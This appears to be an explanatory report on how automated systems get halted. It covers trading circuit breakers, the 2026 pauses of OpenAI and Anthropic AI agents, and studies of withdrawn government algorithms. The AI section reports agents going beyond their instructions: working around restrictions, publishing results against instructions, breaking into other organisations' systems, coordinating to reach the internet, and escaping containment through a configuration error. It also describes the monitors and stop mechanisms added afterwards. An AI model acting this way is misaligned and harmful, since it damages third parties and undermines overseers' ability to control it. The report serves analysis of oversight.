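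People went on arguing about the cause for years. Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, concluded in *Crash Cart* (2010), his statement on the official findings, that there was no single culprit. In 2015 US authorities alleged that Navinder Sarao, a futures trader in London, had contributed by placing large sell orders that he meant to cancel. The five-second pause had not depended on knowing the cause, because a price trigger can stop trading long before anyone agrees on what went wrong.

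From 10 June 2010, the exchanges paused trading in an S&P 500 stock for at least five minutes if its price moved 10 percent within five minutes. They extended these single-stock circuit breakers to other stocks over the following year.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in listed US shares, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 when its order-routing software ran out of control for about 45 minutes. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) gives the SEC's detailed findings, which Knight neither admitted nor denied when it settled.

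Knight had written new code for an NYSE programme that began that day. The code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting on each order, that had once switched on a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but never deleted it. The technician who installed the new code missed one of the eight servers, and Knight had no rule requiring a second person to check. On that server, the flag still switched on Power Peg.

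Power Peg had counted the shares it traded and stopped when it had filled the parent order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the software and did not retest Power Peg. The eighth server therefore kept sending child orders for parent orders that it had already filled. It produced more than 4 million trades from 212 customer orders, or about 19,000 per order.

Starting at 8:01 am, 89 minutes before the market opened, a Knight system sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Once trading began, senior employees saw large positions building up in one account. They had no written guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system, so technicians tried to find the fault while the router kept trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers that were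 working properly, which activated Power Peg on those as well.

Knight's account had a $2 million limit, but nothing stopped orders once the account exceeded it. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and owing about $3.15 billion of shares it had sold but did not own. At that morning's average rate, the router passed $2 million in about a second, too fast for anyone watching a screen to enforce the limit. Knight's monitoring screen also did not display the limit.

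### The Market Access Rule

The SEC had adopted the Market Access Rule in November 2010 to prevent this kind of failure, and according to the SEC, Knight had been violating it for more than a year. The rule requires brokers with direct access to exchanges to have controls that block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, appear to be duplicates, or have an obviously wrong price or size. A broker's chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply.

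A pre-trade limit of this kind caps what the software may do alone. It blocks further orders even if nobody has noticed a problem, or if those who have are looking for the cause in the wrong place. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups.

The circuit breakers introduced in 2010 were poorly suited to stopping Knight Capital's losses. They did not operate until 9:45, 15 minutes into the firm's 45 minutes of faulty trading, and each responded only to the price of one stock. Knight's orders covered 154 stocks, many of which never moved by the 10 percent needed to trigger a halt. A firm can ruin itself through many small losses without moving any one stock's price enough to halt trading in it.

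Knight paid $12 million to settle what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule, and had to hire an independent consultant to review its controls. By then it had merged with GETCO, another trading firm, and remained a registered broker. The SEC required better limits on the software but did not require people to take over the routing.

### How a price band stops a stock

From April 2013, exchanges replaced the 2010 circuit breakers with Limit Up-Limit Down (LULD). The old breakers reacted to completed trades, so a single mistaken trade could halt a stock. LULD instead blocks trades outside a price band and watches the quotes, the prices at which traders offer to buy and sell. The LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) gives the formula:

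price band = reference price ± (reference price × percentage)

The reference price is the average trade price over the previous five minutes. It changes only if the new average differs by at least 1 percent, and no more often than every 30 seconds. For shares above $3, the bands are set 5 percent above and below the reference price for the largest companies and many funds, and 10 percent for most others. Cheaper shares have wider bands.

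Suppose a large company's stock has a reference price of $25, so its band runs from $23.75 to $26.25. A seller's algorithm sells to all the available buyers, and the lowest asking price drops to $23.75, the bottom of the band.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 10:14:00 | The lowest offer reaches $23.75. A 15-second "limit state" begins, and trades can take place only at that price |
| 10:14:15 | Some of the shares on offer at $23.75 remain unsold. Trading pauses on every exchange |
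| 10:19:15 | An auction reopens the stock at $24.20, and the new band runs from $22.99 to $25.41 |

If buyers had taken all the shares at $23.75 within 15 seconds, or the sellers had cancelled their orders, trading would have continued without a pause. Of the 97,195 limit states in 2025, only about one in nine led to a pause.

Whether the Limit Up-Limit Down (LULD) rule pauses trading depends more on how fast a price moves than on how far. A $25 stock that falls steadily by 25 cents a minute can reach $20 after 20 minutes without a pause, because the five-minute average used to set the price limits falls too. LULD can therefore let a price respond to bad news, but it does not protect someone whose software makes a slow, expensive mistake.

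The pause stops people as well as algorithms from trading. Data processors calculate the price bands, and the stock's main exchange declares the pause under rules that leave it little discretion, so nobody has to persuade a chief executive or a minister to act.

### An ordinary day and 24 August 2015

LULD paused trading 10,763 times in 2025, up from 8,787 in 2024. The median day had 37 pauses in 2025, up from 31, and one day in ten had more than 75. The scheme covers almost 10,800 securities, so the 2025 total averages about one pause per security. Pauses were much rarer among large companies, about 1,000 of which together had only one every two or three days.

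There were 1,278 trading pauses on Monday 24 August 2015, about 35 times the daily median for 2025. Asian share prices had fallen sharply, and US investors rushed to sell when the market opened. According to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*, 1,058 of the pauses were in 327 exchange-traded products, mostly funds that hold a collection of assets and trade like a share. An SEC memo describes an outside analysis of 462 such funds, in which 50 paused more than four times and one paused 11 times, for a total of at least 55 minutes at five minutes per pause.

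The market-wide rule did not halt trading on the morning of August 24, 2015, although by then a 7 percent fall in the S&P 500 was enough to trigger a 15-minute halt. The SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015) examines why, and Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility* reproduces its main findings. Many NYSE shares opened late, so the index used their closing prices from Friday. The published index fell only 5.2 percent, while a large fund that tracks it fell 7.8 percent. The rule failed because it relied on an inaccurate reading, as MCAS did when its sensor was faulty.

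A halt might not have helped. The fund hit its low by 9:35 and had recovered past its opening price by 9:40, so a 15-minute halt at the low would have delayed the recovery. Market-wide halts are rare. The only one before 2017 was in October 1997, and there were four in March 2020.

### Do halts calm prices?

Moise and Flaherty found that prices returned to within the earlier band after Limit Up-Limit Down (LULD) pauses. This suggests that many pauses interrupt a brief shortage of buyers or sellers and give others time to step in. The quick rebound after the five-second pause in 2010 fits that explanation. But nobody can observe how the same stock would have traded without the pause, and some of these prices would have recovered anyway.

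The main theoretical objection to halts is the "magnet effect". When a price nears its limit, people who fear being stuck during a halt have a reason to sell early, which pushes the price to the limit sooner. China had an apparent case in January 2016, after introducing a rule that paused the market for 15 minutes when its main index moved 5 percent and closed it for the day at 7 percent. The index hit both limits on 4 January and again on 7 January, when it reached the second within minutes of reopening. The regulator suspended the rule that night. Prices might have fallen that far anyway, but once trading resumed after the pause, anyone who wanted to sell that day had good reason to do so before the second limit closed the market.

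A five-minute pause in one stock gives traders much less reason to rush. Moise and Flaherty found a cluster of LULD events just after 9:45 am, when the bands narrowed to half their opening width, but narrower bands would stop trading more often even if traders ignored them. To show a magnet effect, a study would have to find that prices sped up as they approached the band, compared with similar moves in stocks whose limits were farther away.

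Nadig (2015) noted in *Key Findings On SEC's Aug. 24 Data Dump* that about 60 percent of the halts in August 2015 came while prices were rising from their lows. Those halts slowed a recovery rather than calming panic selling. The ICI, the US fund industry's trade body, argued that exchanges may have added to the volatility by not coordinating how they reopened stocks after a halt. Regulators later approved changes to the reopening process.

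Short pauses seem useful when orders briefly run out, but less useful when investors are selling everything at once or cannot tell what a fund's holdings are worth. The case for LULD over the older circuit breakers is also weaker than LULD's design suggests. Moise and Flaherty found fewer pauses in the largest stocks but more in other stocks, and no overall drop in cancelled trades.

### Trading resumes within minutes

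After a pause and a reopening auction, the same algorithms can trade again. Their owners do not have to explain what happened or show that they have fixed anything. This is reasonable after a temporary lack of buyers, but faulty software can send the same bad orders as soon as the stock reopens, so stopping a router like Knight's requires a limit inside the firm.

Algorithmic trading continued after both failures, and its hours are expanding. As of May 2026, exchanges were due to begin overnight trading that December, as part of a move to 23 hours a day, five days a week. LULD bands apply only from 9:30 am to 4 pm, so the LULD Plan Operating Committee was preparing a proposal to add them from 9 pm to 4 am. Automatic limits are more important at those hours because fewer American traders are awake to notice a mistake.

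## Pauses of AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic decided case by case when to stop their AI agents and when to restart them, unlike stock exchanges, which halt trading under rules agreed in advance. An AI agent is a model that takes actions through software tools over many steps. It might write a program, run it, read the error message and try again for hours, without anyone approving each step. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, Anthropic makes Claude, and both companies use agents in their own research. Most of the pauses came after agents went beyond their instructions, and some of those agents broke into other organisations' computers.

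### Stopping training and stopping actions

News reports described most of these steps as pauses in training, but pausing training does not always stop a model from acting. During pre-training, a model learns from a large dataset and takes no actions, so delaying pre-training withdraws no decision authority. During reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and is rewarded for succeeding. If the tasks involve tools, the model runs real code on the company's computers, and pausing the training stops it from doing so.

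A company can also withdraw its agents' permission to act directly by barring them from running code or reaching the internet. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that many controls on AI assistants work one action at a time, blocking forbidden actions, asking the user to approve sensitive ones and allowing the rest. On the five-position scale of automation, an agent under these controls acts alone for most steps and needs approval for a few.

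### A long-running model inside OpenAI

In the first half of 2026, OpenAI let staff make limited use of a model designed to work on its own for very long periods. The company had credited this model with disproving the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a long-standing claim in geometry. Earlier models usually gave up when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. In one case it published its results on a public website, despite instructions to share them only inside the company.

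OpenAI noticed the behaviour while monitoring the model's use and paused access. It wrote new tests based on the failures and trained the model to retain its instructions better in long sessions. It also built a monitor that reviews a whole session. If an agent takes 500 steps and each looks harmless, a control that checks single actions will pass them all, even if together they do something nobody would have approved. The new monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether the agent may continue.

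Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. OpenAI then gave the model narrower access than it had before the suspension, under this extra supervision. The company disclosed the episode on 20 July, several weeks after restoring access, and did not say how long the pause lasted.

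### The Hugging Face intrusion and OpenAI's summer pause

The next day OpenAI disclosed a much more serious incident, in which its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, during a test of their hacking ability. Hugging Face had detected the intrusion a week earlier, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announes delay in training company's latest AI model*. OpenAI later reported that before the intrusion, the agents had used an improvised message board to share ways of reaching the internet.

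OpenAI had missed an earlier chance to stop the agents. By 4 July their activity had caused an outage in an internal system, and the next day the company opened a security incident. OpenAI writes that its security team closed a known weakness, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the system, and that the tests then resumed. The company did not reduce what the agents could do. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, the blogger thezvi points out that the underlying problem had lasted for months and that OpenAI noticed it only after the attack on another company.

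OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that after the intrusion, the company paused training and immediately stopped its most advanced models from doing any work in its research clusters that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed each kind of work separately before letting it resume.

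OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It held back its largest planned training run for longer, partly because of preliminary evidence about an upcoming model called Astra. On 7 August the company determined that Astra might be able to carry out serious cyberattacks without human guidance. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and its release, although the model had not taken part in the Hugging Face intrusion. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the large run restarted on 28 August, once the company had put new safety and security requirements in place.

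Customers could still use OpenAI's products during the pause. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller training runs and work on customer-facing products continued. OpenAI had a reason to treat its public products differently, because it had run the hacking test without their safeguards. It said that later testing suggested those safeguards would have prevented the intrusion.

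The new controls relied mainly on other software. Before the summer, OpenAI had not monitored every run in which a model used tools. It now required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which its more capable models used tools. It aimed to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. For the most serious alerts, staff were expected to pause the work unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm. An agent could therefore continue for up to an hour after detection, longer than Knight Capital's faulty router ran.

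OpenAI estimated that monitoring on this scale used about 20 percent as much computing power as running the monitored models. A company under pressure to cut costs would have some reason to reduce it later.

### Anthropic's halted tests and training environments

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,000 of its own past test runs, and on 30 July it announced that Claude models had broken into three organisations. The models were taking part in hacking tests run by an outside partner, whose test environment was mistakenly connected to the internet. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that during its own tests a Claude model with permission to use the internet had taken actions there that it was not permitted to take.

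According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company then paused hacking tests by outside partners on its unreleased models, and briefly paused its own tests. It also paused for several weeks the riskier reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks.

Anthropic resumed internal hacking tests after adding software that watches for attempts to leave the test environment. When the software detects one, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Before outside testers could restart, they had to commit to isolating the models, checking the isolation before every test, telling the model exactly what was off limits and monitoring it as it worked. By 31 August, both kinds of test and most of the training had resumed. Some risky environments stayed closed until staff could review them by hand or Anthropic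 could install an updated version of the monitoring software.

Anthropic had taken precautions earlier in the year, but it admits that they largely missed its tests, especially those that partners ran on its behalf. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month because its checks could not keep up with the number of new environments. It found problems in more than 10 percent of the environments in use and put those back only after repairing them. Human reviewers still sometimes dismissed the software's warnings as false alarms and left flawed environments in training.

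Anthropic's pre-release checks had also missed the problem. In September the company wrote that these checks "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present" (misalignment is behaviour that departs from what the developer intended). It then added tests aimed directly at the behaviour. Developers who use pre-release checks to decide what an agent may do have to allow for failures that the checks were not designed to find.

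### Eleven days in September

On 20 September, three weeks after OpenAI restarted its large training run, another agent, a research model in training, used a configuration error to gain limited internet access and contacted a chatbot outside the company. This time OpenAI's own monitor detected the problem, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. But the mechanism meant to stop the run failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

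OpenAI stopped the run and then went further than it had in the summer. The Press Trust of India reported that the company paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any use of them with tools, a term the company said it defined broadly. OpenAI thus withdrew the models' permission to act as well as pausing their training, because staff could no longer give them tools for other research.

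Some reports gave a different trigger for the pause. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026), an Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times, placed the decision hours after OpenAI disclosed on 25 September that its agents had acted in unexpected ways while searching US government websites over the summer. The agencies said that nobody had obtained non-public information. Transluce, an outside group that evaluates AI, said that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack an Education Department website, which OpenAI had not confirmed. These events added to the pressure on the company, but its own incident report links the pause to 20 September.

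OpenAI said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" in place. It had teams of agents try to escape from its research systems, and they found previously unknown flaws that let them reach the internet. The company fixed these flaws, tightened its network restrictions and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. It resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of the models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The models returned without internet access.

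OpenAI later announced Control Room, a central system for stopping models. Each time a model is about to produce output in a research job, the software running it must get permission from Control Room. If a person or the monitor has stopped the job, Control Room denies the request, and the model halts within 35 seconds of the decision to stop. If Control Room breaks down, the most advanced research models stop until it recovers. Unlike Knight's router, an agent under this system cannot continue without new permission.

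### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

During the September pause, OpenAI also halted the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a newer version of Astra. KTVU reported that OpenAI made the decision on 28 September because its researchers had raised safety concerns. The company said it had to balance the model's capability against its unauthorised behaviour. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its permissions in internal tests.

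Unlike in the other cases, the public never had the model, so OpenAI withheld decision authority from GPT-6.1 Astra in customers' hands rather than taking it back. The decision resembles the project cancellations that Johnson and colleagues count as abandonment, except that OpenAI could still release the model later. News reports gave neither a new release date nor the results the model would have to achieve first.

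Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had called the original Astra its "most aligned model to date". In tests modelled on the Hugging Face incident, an older model without its usual safeguards had attacked off-limits systems 56 percent of the time, while Astra had never done so. The problems with GPT-6.1 Astra suggest that a new version should be tested again before it is given the same freedom, even if the previous version did well.

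### Anthropic's delay without an incident

On 30 November Anthropic announced that it had postponed the pre-training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, said that no incident had caused the decision and that the company wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety", according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The company moved engineers from improving the models' abilities to working on safety and security.

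Amodei announced a delay in pre-training, which takes no authority from any existing agent, and other measures that limit what new models may do. Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models, its most advanced, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to help build later ones, because a model that immediately improves its successor could speed up development beyond what people can supervise. The wait keeps the new model out of the work where Anthropic thinks a mistake could spread furthest.

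UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) points out that the wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommends. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continued during the delay and will make up for some of the lost time. Amodei said Anthropic would extend the delay if its safety work had not progressed enough by January.

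### Can the companies be relied on to stop?

OpenAI presents its summer pause as proof that it keeps its promise to slow down or stop when it cannot make a system safe enough. Both companies' conduct supports this view, since they delayed valuable work while competing with each other and preparing to go public. Amodei called Anthropic's delays costly, and the company announced the longest of them 11 days after its stock-market debut, when investors had strong reason to want new models quickly.

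The pauses also led to better controls. In July an outside company discovered the intrusion, but in September OpenAI's own monitor caught the escape. That suggests the monitoring added over the summer worked, although the evidence comes from OpenAI. The September pause gave the company time to find flaws it had not known about, which an agent might otherwise have found first.

Critics have good reason to doubt that the pauses took much restraint. They were short and didn't affect most of the companies' business. *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, a LessWrong commentary, judged that Anthropic's training pause seemed smaller than OpenAI's and noted that the company had said relatively little about it. No law required either company to stop. In February, Anthropic had dropped a commitment to pause training if its models' capabilities outgrew its ability to control them, according to Axios'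 *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

The public also had to rely on the companies for nearly everything it knew about the pauses, and often learned of them late.

| What stopped | Who found the problem | How long it lasted | When the company announced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use of OpenAI's long-running model | OpenAI | Not published | Several weeks after access returned |
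| OpenAI's reinforcement learning on models for release | Hugging Face | Two weeks, but until 28 August for the largest run | 18 August |
| Anthropic's riskier training environments | Anthropic and the UK institute | Several weeks, longer for some | 31 August, when most training had resumed |
| Training and tool use of OpenAI's most capable models | OpenAI | 11 days | 25 September, five days after it began |

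On 14 August, Anthropic said that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its latest risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). More than two weeks later, it disclosed that it had stopped some of its training that summer. The pause was limited to certain training environments, so it did not strictly contradict the earlier statement about models, but until then readers would hardly have guessed that it had happened.

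OpenAI announced its September pause while it was still in force but did not announce the restart until 23 October, 22 days after it happened. Earlier in the year, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the AI safety group Redwood Research had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review, according to *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. OpenAI told the two groups it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected the safeguards in its products, but they had not verified the fixes.

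The length of a pause is a weak measure of whether it was adequate, since a configuration error may take only days to fix. Who decides that the fix is good enough matters more. After the second 737 MAX crash, Boeing had to satisfy the FAA before airlines could fly the plane again, but OpenAI judged for itself that its systems were ready on 28 August. A model escaped 23 days later. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the security upgrades made after the Hugging Face attack had proved insufficient. OpenAI then decided by itself again to restart on 1 October.

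Amodei does not think voluntary restraint is enough and wants US law to require outside testing and let a regulator block dangerous models. In October Anthropic agreed to let METR evaluate its models and safety practices independently. METR can say whether it thinks the safeguards are ready, but Anthropic will still decide whether pre-training starts in January.

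## What triggers withdrawal

OpenAI and Anthropic each decided for themselves when to stop their agents. Two collections of cases, mostly involving older and simpler systems, help to show how common withdrawal is and what else prompts it. *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) lists 61 government systems that were cancelled, paused or banned. Johnson and colleagues studied 40 campaigns against algorithms used by companies and governments, and in 24 the organisation abandoned the algorithm.

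### Sixty-one government systems

Between February and September 2020, Redden and colleagues at the Data Justice Lab, a research group, asked researchers and campaigners in several countries for examples and searched news reports, government documents and websites by keyword. They found 61 systems, of which 33 were in North America and 32 were in policing and law. They also studied 12 systems more closely and interviewed 23 people about them. The search ended two years before the report came out, so the list does not include the later decisions by Rotterdam and Amsterdam to drop their welfare models.

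| Stage at which the system stopped | Systems |
|---|---|
| Investigation or development | 3 |
| After a pilot or test | 9 |
| After the agency had put it into use | 31 |
| Pre-emptive ban or moratorium | 18 |

A pre-emptive ban takes no authority away from a system, because the system has none yet. However, many of the 18 bans covered facial recognition, which some police forces may already have tried through outside suppliers. Governments probably took back decision authority fewer than 31 times, since some of the systems in use, such as SyRI, only gave advice.

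The researchers also recorded what had influenced each decision.

| Factor | Systems |
|---|---|
| The agency's doubts about effectiveness | 31 |
| Criticism or protest from civil society | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Government concern about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
| Critical government review | 12 |
| Political intervention | 8 |
| Problems with procurement or ownership | 6 |
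| Other | 5 |
| A company withdrawing its product | 3 |

These add up to 147, or about 2.4 factors per system. If a police force drops a program after a newspaper investigation, a protest and a critical audit, the case appears in three rows. The top row therefore shows only that doubts about effectiveness were present in half of the cases, not that they were the most common trigger. Redden and colleagues say in a note that they could be sure of the cause when a court had ordered a stop, but that the influence of press coverage was much harder to establish. Often a journalist revealed that a system existed, and the authorities then paused it for several reasons at once.

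Of the 31 systems already in use, 18 ended as a result of a government review or a legal challenge, and critical media coverage played a part in 17 cases. Agencies that were still experimenting could stop with less conflict. The German state of Baden-Württemberg, for example, tried the predictive policing program PRECOBS for four years and decided not to keep it after considering an independent review the state had invited.

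"Legal action" in this table includes votes by city councils. Nine of the 19 cases were council votes to ban facial recognition or predictive policing, usually after years of campaigning. A council can ban a technology because voters dislike it, without anyone proving that the police broke the law. The other ten cases were legal challenges, of which eight succeeded, one was still pending, and one became unnecessary because the government stopped the system first. The eight successful challenges also varied. One was a dispute between the state of Indiana and its contractor, IBM, over damages for a failed attempt to automate benefits, so it was at least partly about who should pay.

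### Forty campaigns and six phases

Johnson and colleagues started with cases they knew, searched three databases of AI incidents, and asked academics and activists for more. They chose 40 well-documented cases from a range of fields, 16 of them outside the United States, and stopped adding cases when new ones produced no new themes. Cases chosen this way can show how campaigns work but not how often they succeed, so 24 out of 40 is not a success rate. The researchers also defined abandonment loosely, counting a product with many customers as abandoned if one of them dropped it. For example, the Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol, a program that predicts where crimes will happen, while dozens of other US cities still had contracts.

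At least five cases, including SyRI and PredPol, appear in both collections, so the two studies' agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Both studies also rely heavily on published accounts, which can be wrong. Johnson and colleagues write that SyRI had falsely predicted fraud by thousands of residents, but the Dutch court made no such finding.

The withdrawal of the chatbot Tessa shows the researchers' six phases in quick succession. The US National Eating Disorders Association released Tessa in February 2022 to help people worried about food and their bodies. In May 2023 the broadcaster NPR reported that the association had fired its helpline staff after they decided to unionise, and planned to direct people to Tessa instead. The report drew critics' attention to the chatbot (discovery). Five days later an activist posted screenshots of Tessa giving advice that could trigger an eating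 disorder, such as counting calories (diagnosis), and her post went viral (dissemination). A vice-president of the association accused her of lying, then retracted the accusation (dialogue). Two days after the post, the association announced that it would shut Tessa down (decision and death).

The same phases took more than three years in Pittsburgh. The city began a predictive policing pilot in February 2017 without telling residents, who found out in October 2018 when the researchers involved published a paper. Students requested records and, in June 2020, gathered about 3,600 signatures on a petition. The city said the pilot had ended, and in September the council banned predictive policing.

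Automated systems can survive after an agency stops using them. When the Los Angeles police dropped PredPol, their decision applied only to their own use of the program. A month later, the company that sold it renamed itself Geolitica. Another police-technology company later bought some of Geolitica's intellectual property and kept versions of the software going.

### Seven factors that speed or delay the end

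Johnson and colleagues compared algorithms that were withdrawn within days with those that lasted for months or years, and grouped the differences into seven factors.

| Factor | What they found |
|---|---|
| Users or subjects | Consumer products fell faster than systems used on people who might not know about them |
| Value proposition | When owners stated their purpose clearly, such as cutting care costs, campaigners could argue against it |
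| Dependencies | Organisations could drop a stand-alone chatbot more easily than software on which other work relied |
| Public notice | Systems introduced quietly often ran for months or years before anyone objected |
| Access for auditors | Independent audits were very effective, but many outsiders could not test the system |
| Visibility of criticism | Press coverage and viral posts brought quicker responses |
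| Oversight and regulation | Passing an explicit ban took far less time than suing under an existing law |

These comparisons are qualitative. The researchers use "significantly" longer to describe a pattern in their timelines, and they did not run a statistical test. The factors also tend to occur together. Tessa was a consumer product, anyone could test it, little else depended on it, and the criticism was highly visible. This case therefore can't show which of the four factors mattered most.

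State staff in Oregon used a child-welfare tool to screen reports of possible neglect. The families concerned could not test it, a factor that tends to slow withdrawal. The state had piloted the tool for four years when it decided to drop it, only two weeks after an Associated Press investigation of such tools. A US senator had contacted the department straight after the story. The case is limited evidence, but publicity seems to have outweighed the families' lack of access here.

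Early notice can help, as it did in Missouri. Before using an algorithm to decide who qualified for home care, the state published its plan. Legal aid groups and outside researchers worked with nurses to fill in assessments for 1,200 patients, and found that the algorithm would cut off a large group of them. People in Arkansas had no such warning and learned what their state's new algorithm did only when it cut their hours of care.

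### Owners' choices and court orders

In most cases of abandonment, an organisation that built or used the system chose to stop. When a court or regulator forced the end, it always took much longer, often several years. In Idaho, an algorithm cut disabled people's care budgets, and their lawyers spent more than $40,000 on experts and 2,000 hours of their own time before they won a settlement.

Courts are slow, but part of this difference arises because people seldom sue an organisation that has already agreed to stop. The court cases are therefore mainly those in which the owner refused. The Idaho campaigners might not have won sooner by relying on publicity instead.

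The date of an official ban can also make withdrawal look slower than it was. The US drugstore chain Rite Aid stopped using facial recognition in 2020 after a Reuters investigation, and in 2023 the Federal Trade Commission banned it from using the technology for five years. Dating the withdrawal to the ban would add three years when the system was no longer in use. The ban still mattered because it prevented Rite Aid from resuming facial recognition during those five years.

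"By choice" also covers cases ranging from an agency that drops a system after its own tests to one that drops it a week before a hearing it expects to lose. This may explain why the two studies seem to disagree, since Redden and colleagues attribute more than half of the decisions to end systems in use to reviews or legal challenges. They also looked only at governments, while many of the owners who gave in quickly in the other collection were companies that could lose customers.

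### How people react to an algorithm's mistakes

Psychologists who study individuals find that people give up on good algorithms too soon. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments with 2,367 participants in total. In the first, participants acted as business school admissions officers. They read the applications of real former students and predicted each student's percentile rank among classmates. A statistical model made predictions from the same information.

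The experimenters randomly assigned people to four groups. One group made 15 practice predictions about students and saw how accurate they were, a second saw the model's predictions and their accuracy, a third did both, and a fourth skipped the practice. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for their own predictions or the model's on ten more students, earning $1 for each prediction within five percentiles of the truth.

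The model was more accurate in all five experiments. People's errors were 15 to 29 percent larger than the model's in the admissions task, and 90 to 97 percent larger in a second task, ranking US states by number of airline passengers. But people who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it than people who had not. Of the 741 participants who practised alongside the model, 610 saw it do better than the human forecaster. In three of the four experiments that allowed a comparison, even these participants were significantly less likely to choose the model than people who had never seen its results.

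Participants rated their confidence in the model lower after seeing it make mistakes in all four of those experiments. Seeing a human make larger mistakes clearly lowered their confidence in the human in only one. People seem to treat an algorithm's error as a sign of how it will always behave, and their own as an isolated mistake.

Participants' choice to use their own predictions was understandable, however. In the first experiment, both people and the model missed the five-percentile target more than 80% of the time, so participants who had practised alongside the model were comparing two poor records. The model's predictions would have earned an average of $1.78 out of a possible $10, compared with $1.38 for people's own, so the choice cost participants about 40 cents.

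In six other experiments, reported in *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019), ordinary people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a person. This is compatible with the 2015 experiments, in which people who had not seen the model's results also had more confidence in it than in the human. Trust in an algorithm may start high and fall quickly once people see it fail.

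### Letting people adjust the output

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) tested a remedy. Participants again chose between a model's forecasts and their own, but some could change the model's forecasts if they chose it. The table shows how many chose the model.

| Task | No changes allowed | Some changes allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Students' test scores, in a laboratory | 32% | 73% if they could overrule 10 of 20 forecasts; 76% if they could move each by up to 10 percentiles |
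| States' airline passengers, online | 47% | 77% if they could overrule 10 of 20; 75% if they could move each by up to 5 ranks |
| Students' test scores, online | 47% | 71% for up to 10 percentiles; 71% for up to 5; 68% for up to 2 |

The size of the permitted change made hardly any difference to whether people accepted the model. In the test-score task, the model was wrong by 17.5 percentiles on average, so a two-percentile change could not correct much. People accepted the model anyway, and those with a two-percentile limit moved its forecasts by only 1.33 on average. In a fourth experiment, people who had been able to adjust the forecasts were also more willing to keep using the model after they learned how it had performed.

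Letting people adjust a model's forecasts is an easy way to get them to use a better forecasting method. But in the airline task, people who could completely overrule ten forecasts were no more accurate than people who had to use the model's forecasts unchanged or not at all, because many of their changes were large and wrong.

The same finding is less comforting if the software refuses benefits. If an agency let its clerks change each award by a few dollars, they might well, on this evidence, become more tolerant of the software's errors. The software would still make almost the whole decision, and the people best placed to notice its errors would be less inclined to stop using it. Nobody has tested this in a benefits office, and the participants were forecasting for small bonuses, so it is a risk to look for when an organisation offers "human control" as a repair.

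### Why organisations hold on for longer

People in these experiments rejected a useful model after at most 15 predictions. The Australian government kept Robodebt for about five years after its lawyers first warned about it. The participants saw every error at once, bore the cost themselves and could switch by ticking a box. In a welfare agency, the claimant bears the cost of an error, and the official who could stop the system may never see it. Zillow had its own money at risk, and its managers closed the home-buying business within a month of analysts' reports that it had overpaid.

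Organisations also have to find another way of doing the work. Johnson and colleagues write that officials "scrambled" to develop a new process after courts ruled against algorithms that assessed people's eligibility for care, which could mean training human assessors. The researchers recommend that owners plan and budget for a fallback before they need one. Such a plan would make it easier to stop a bad system and make the threat to stop more believable to its supplier.

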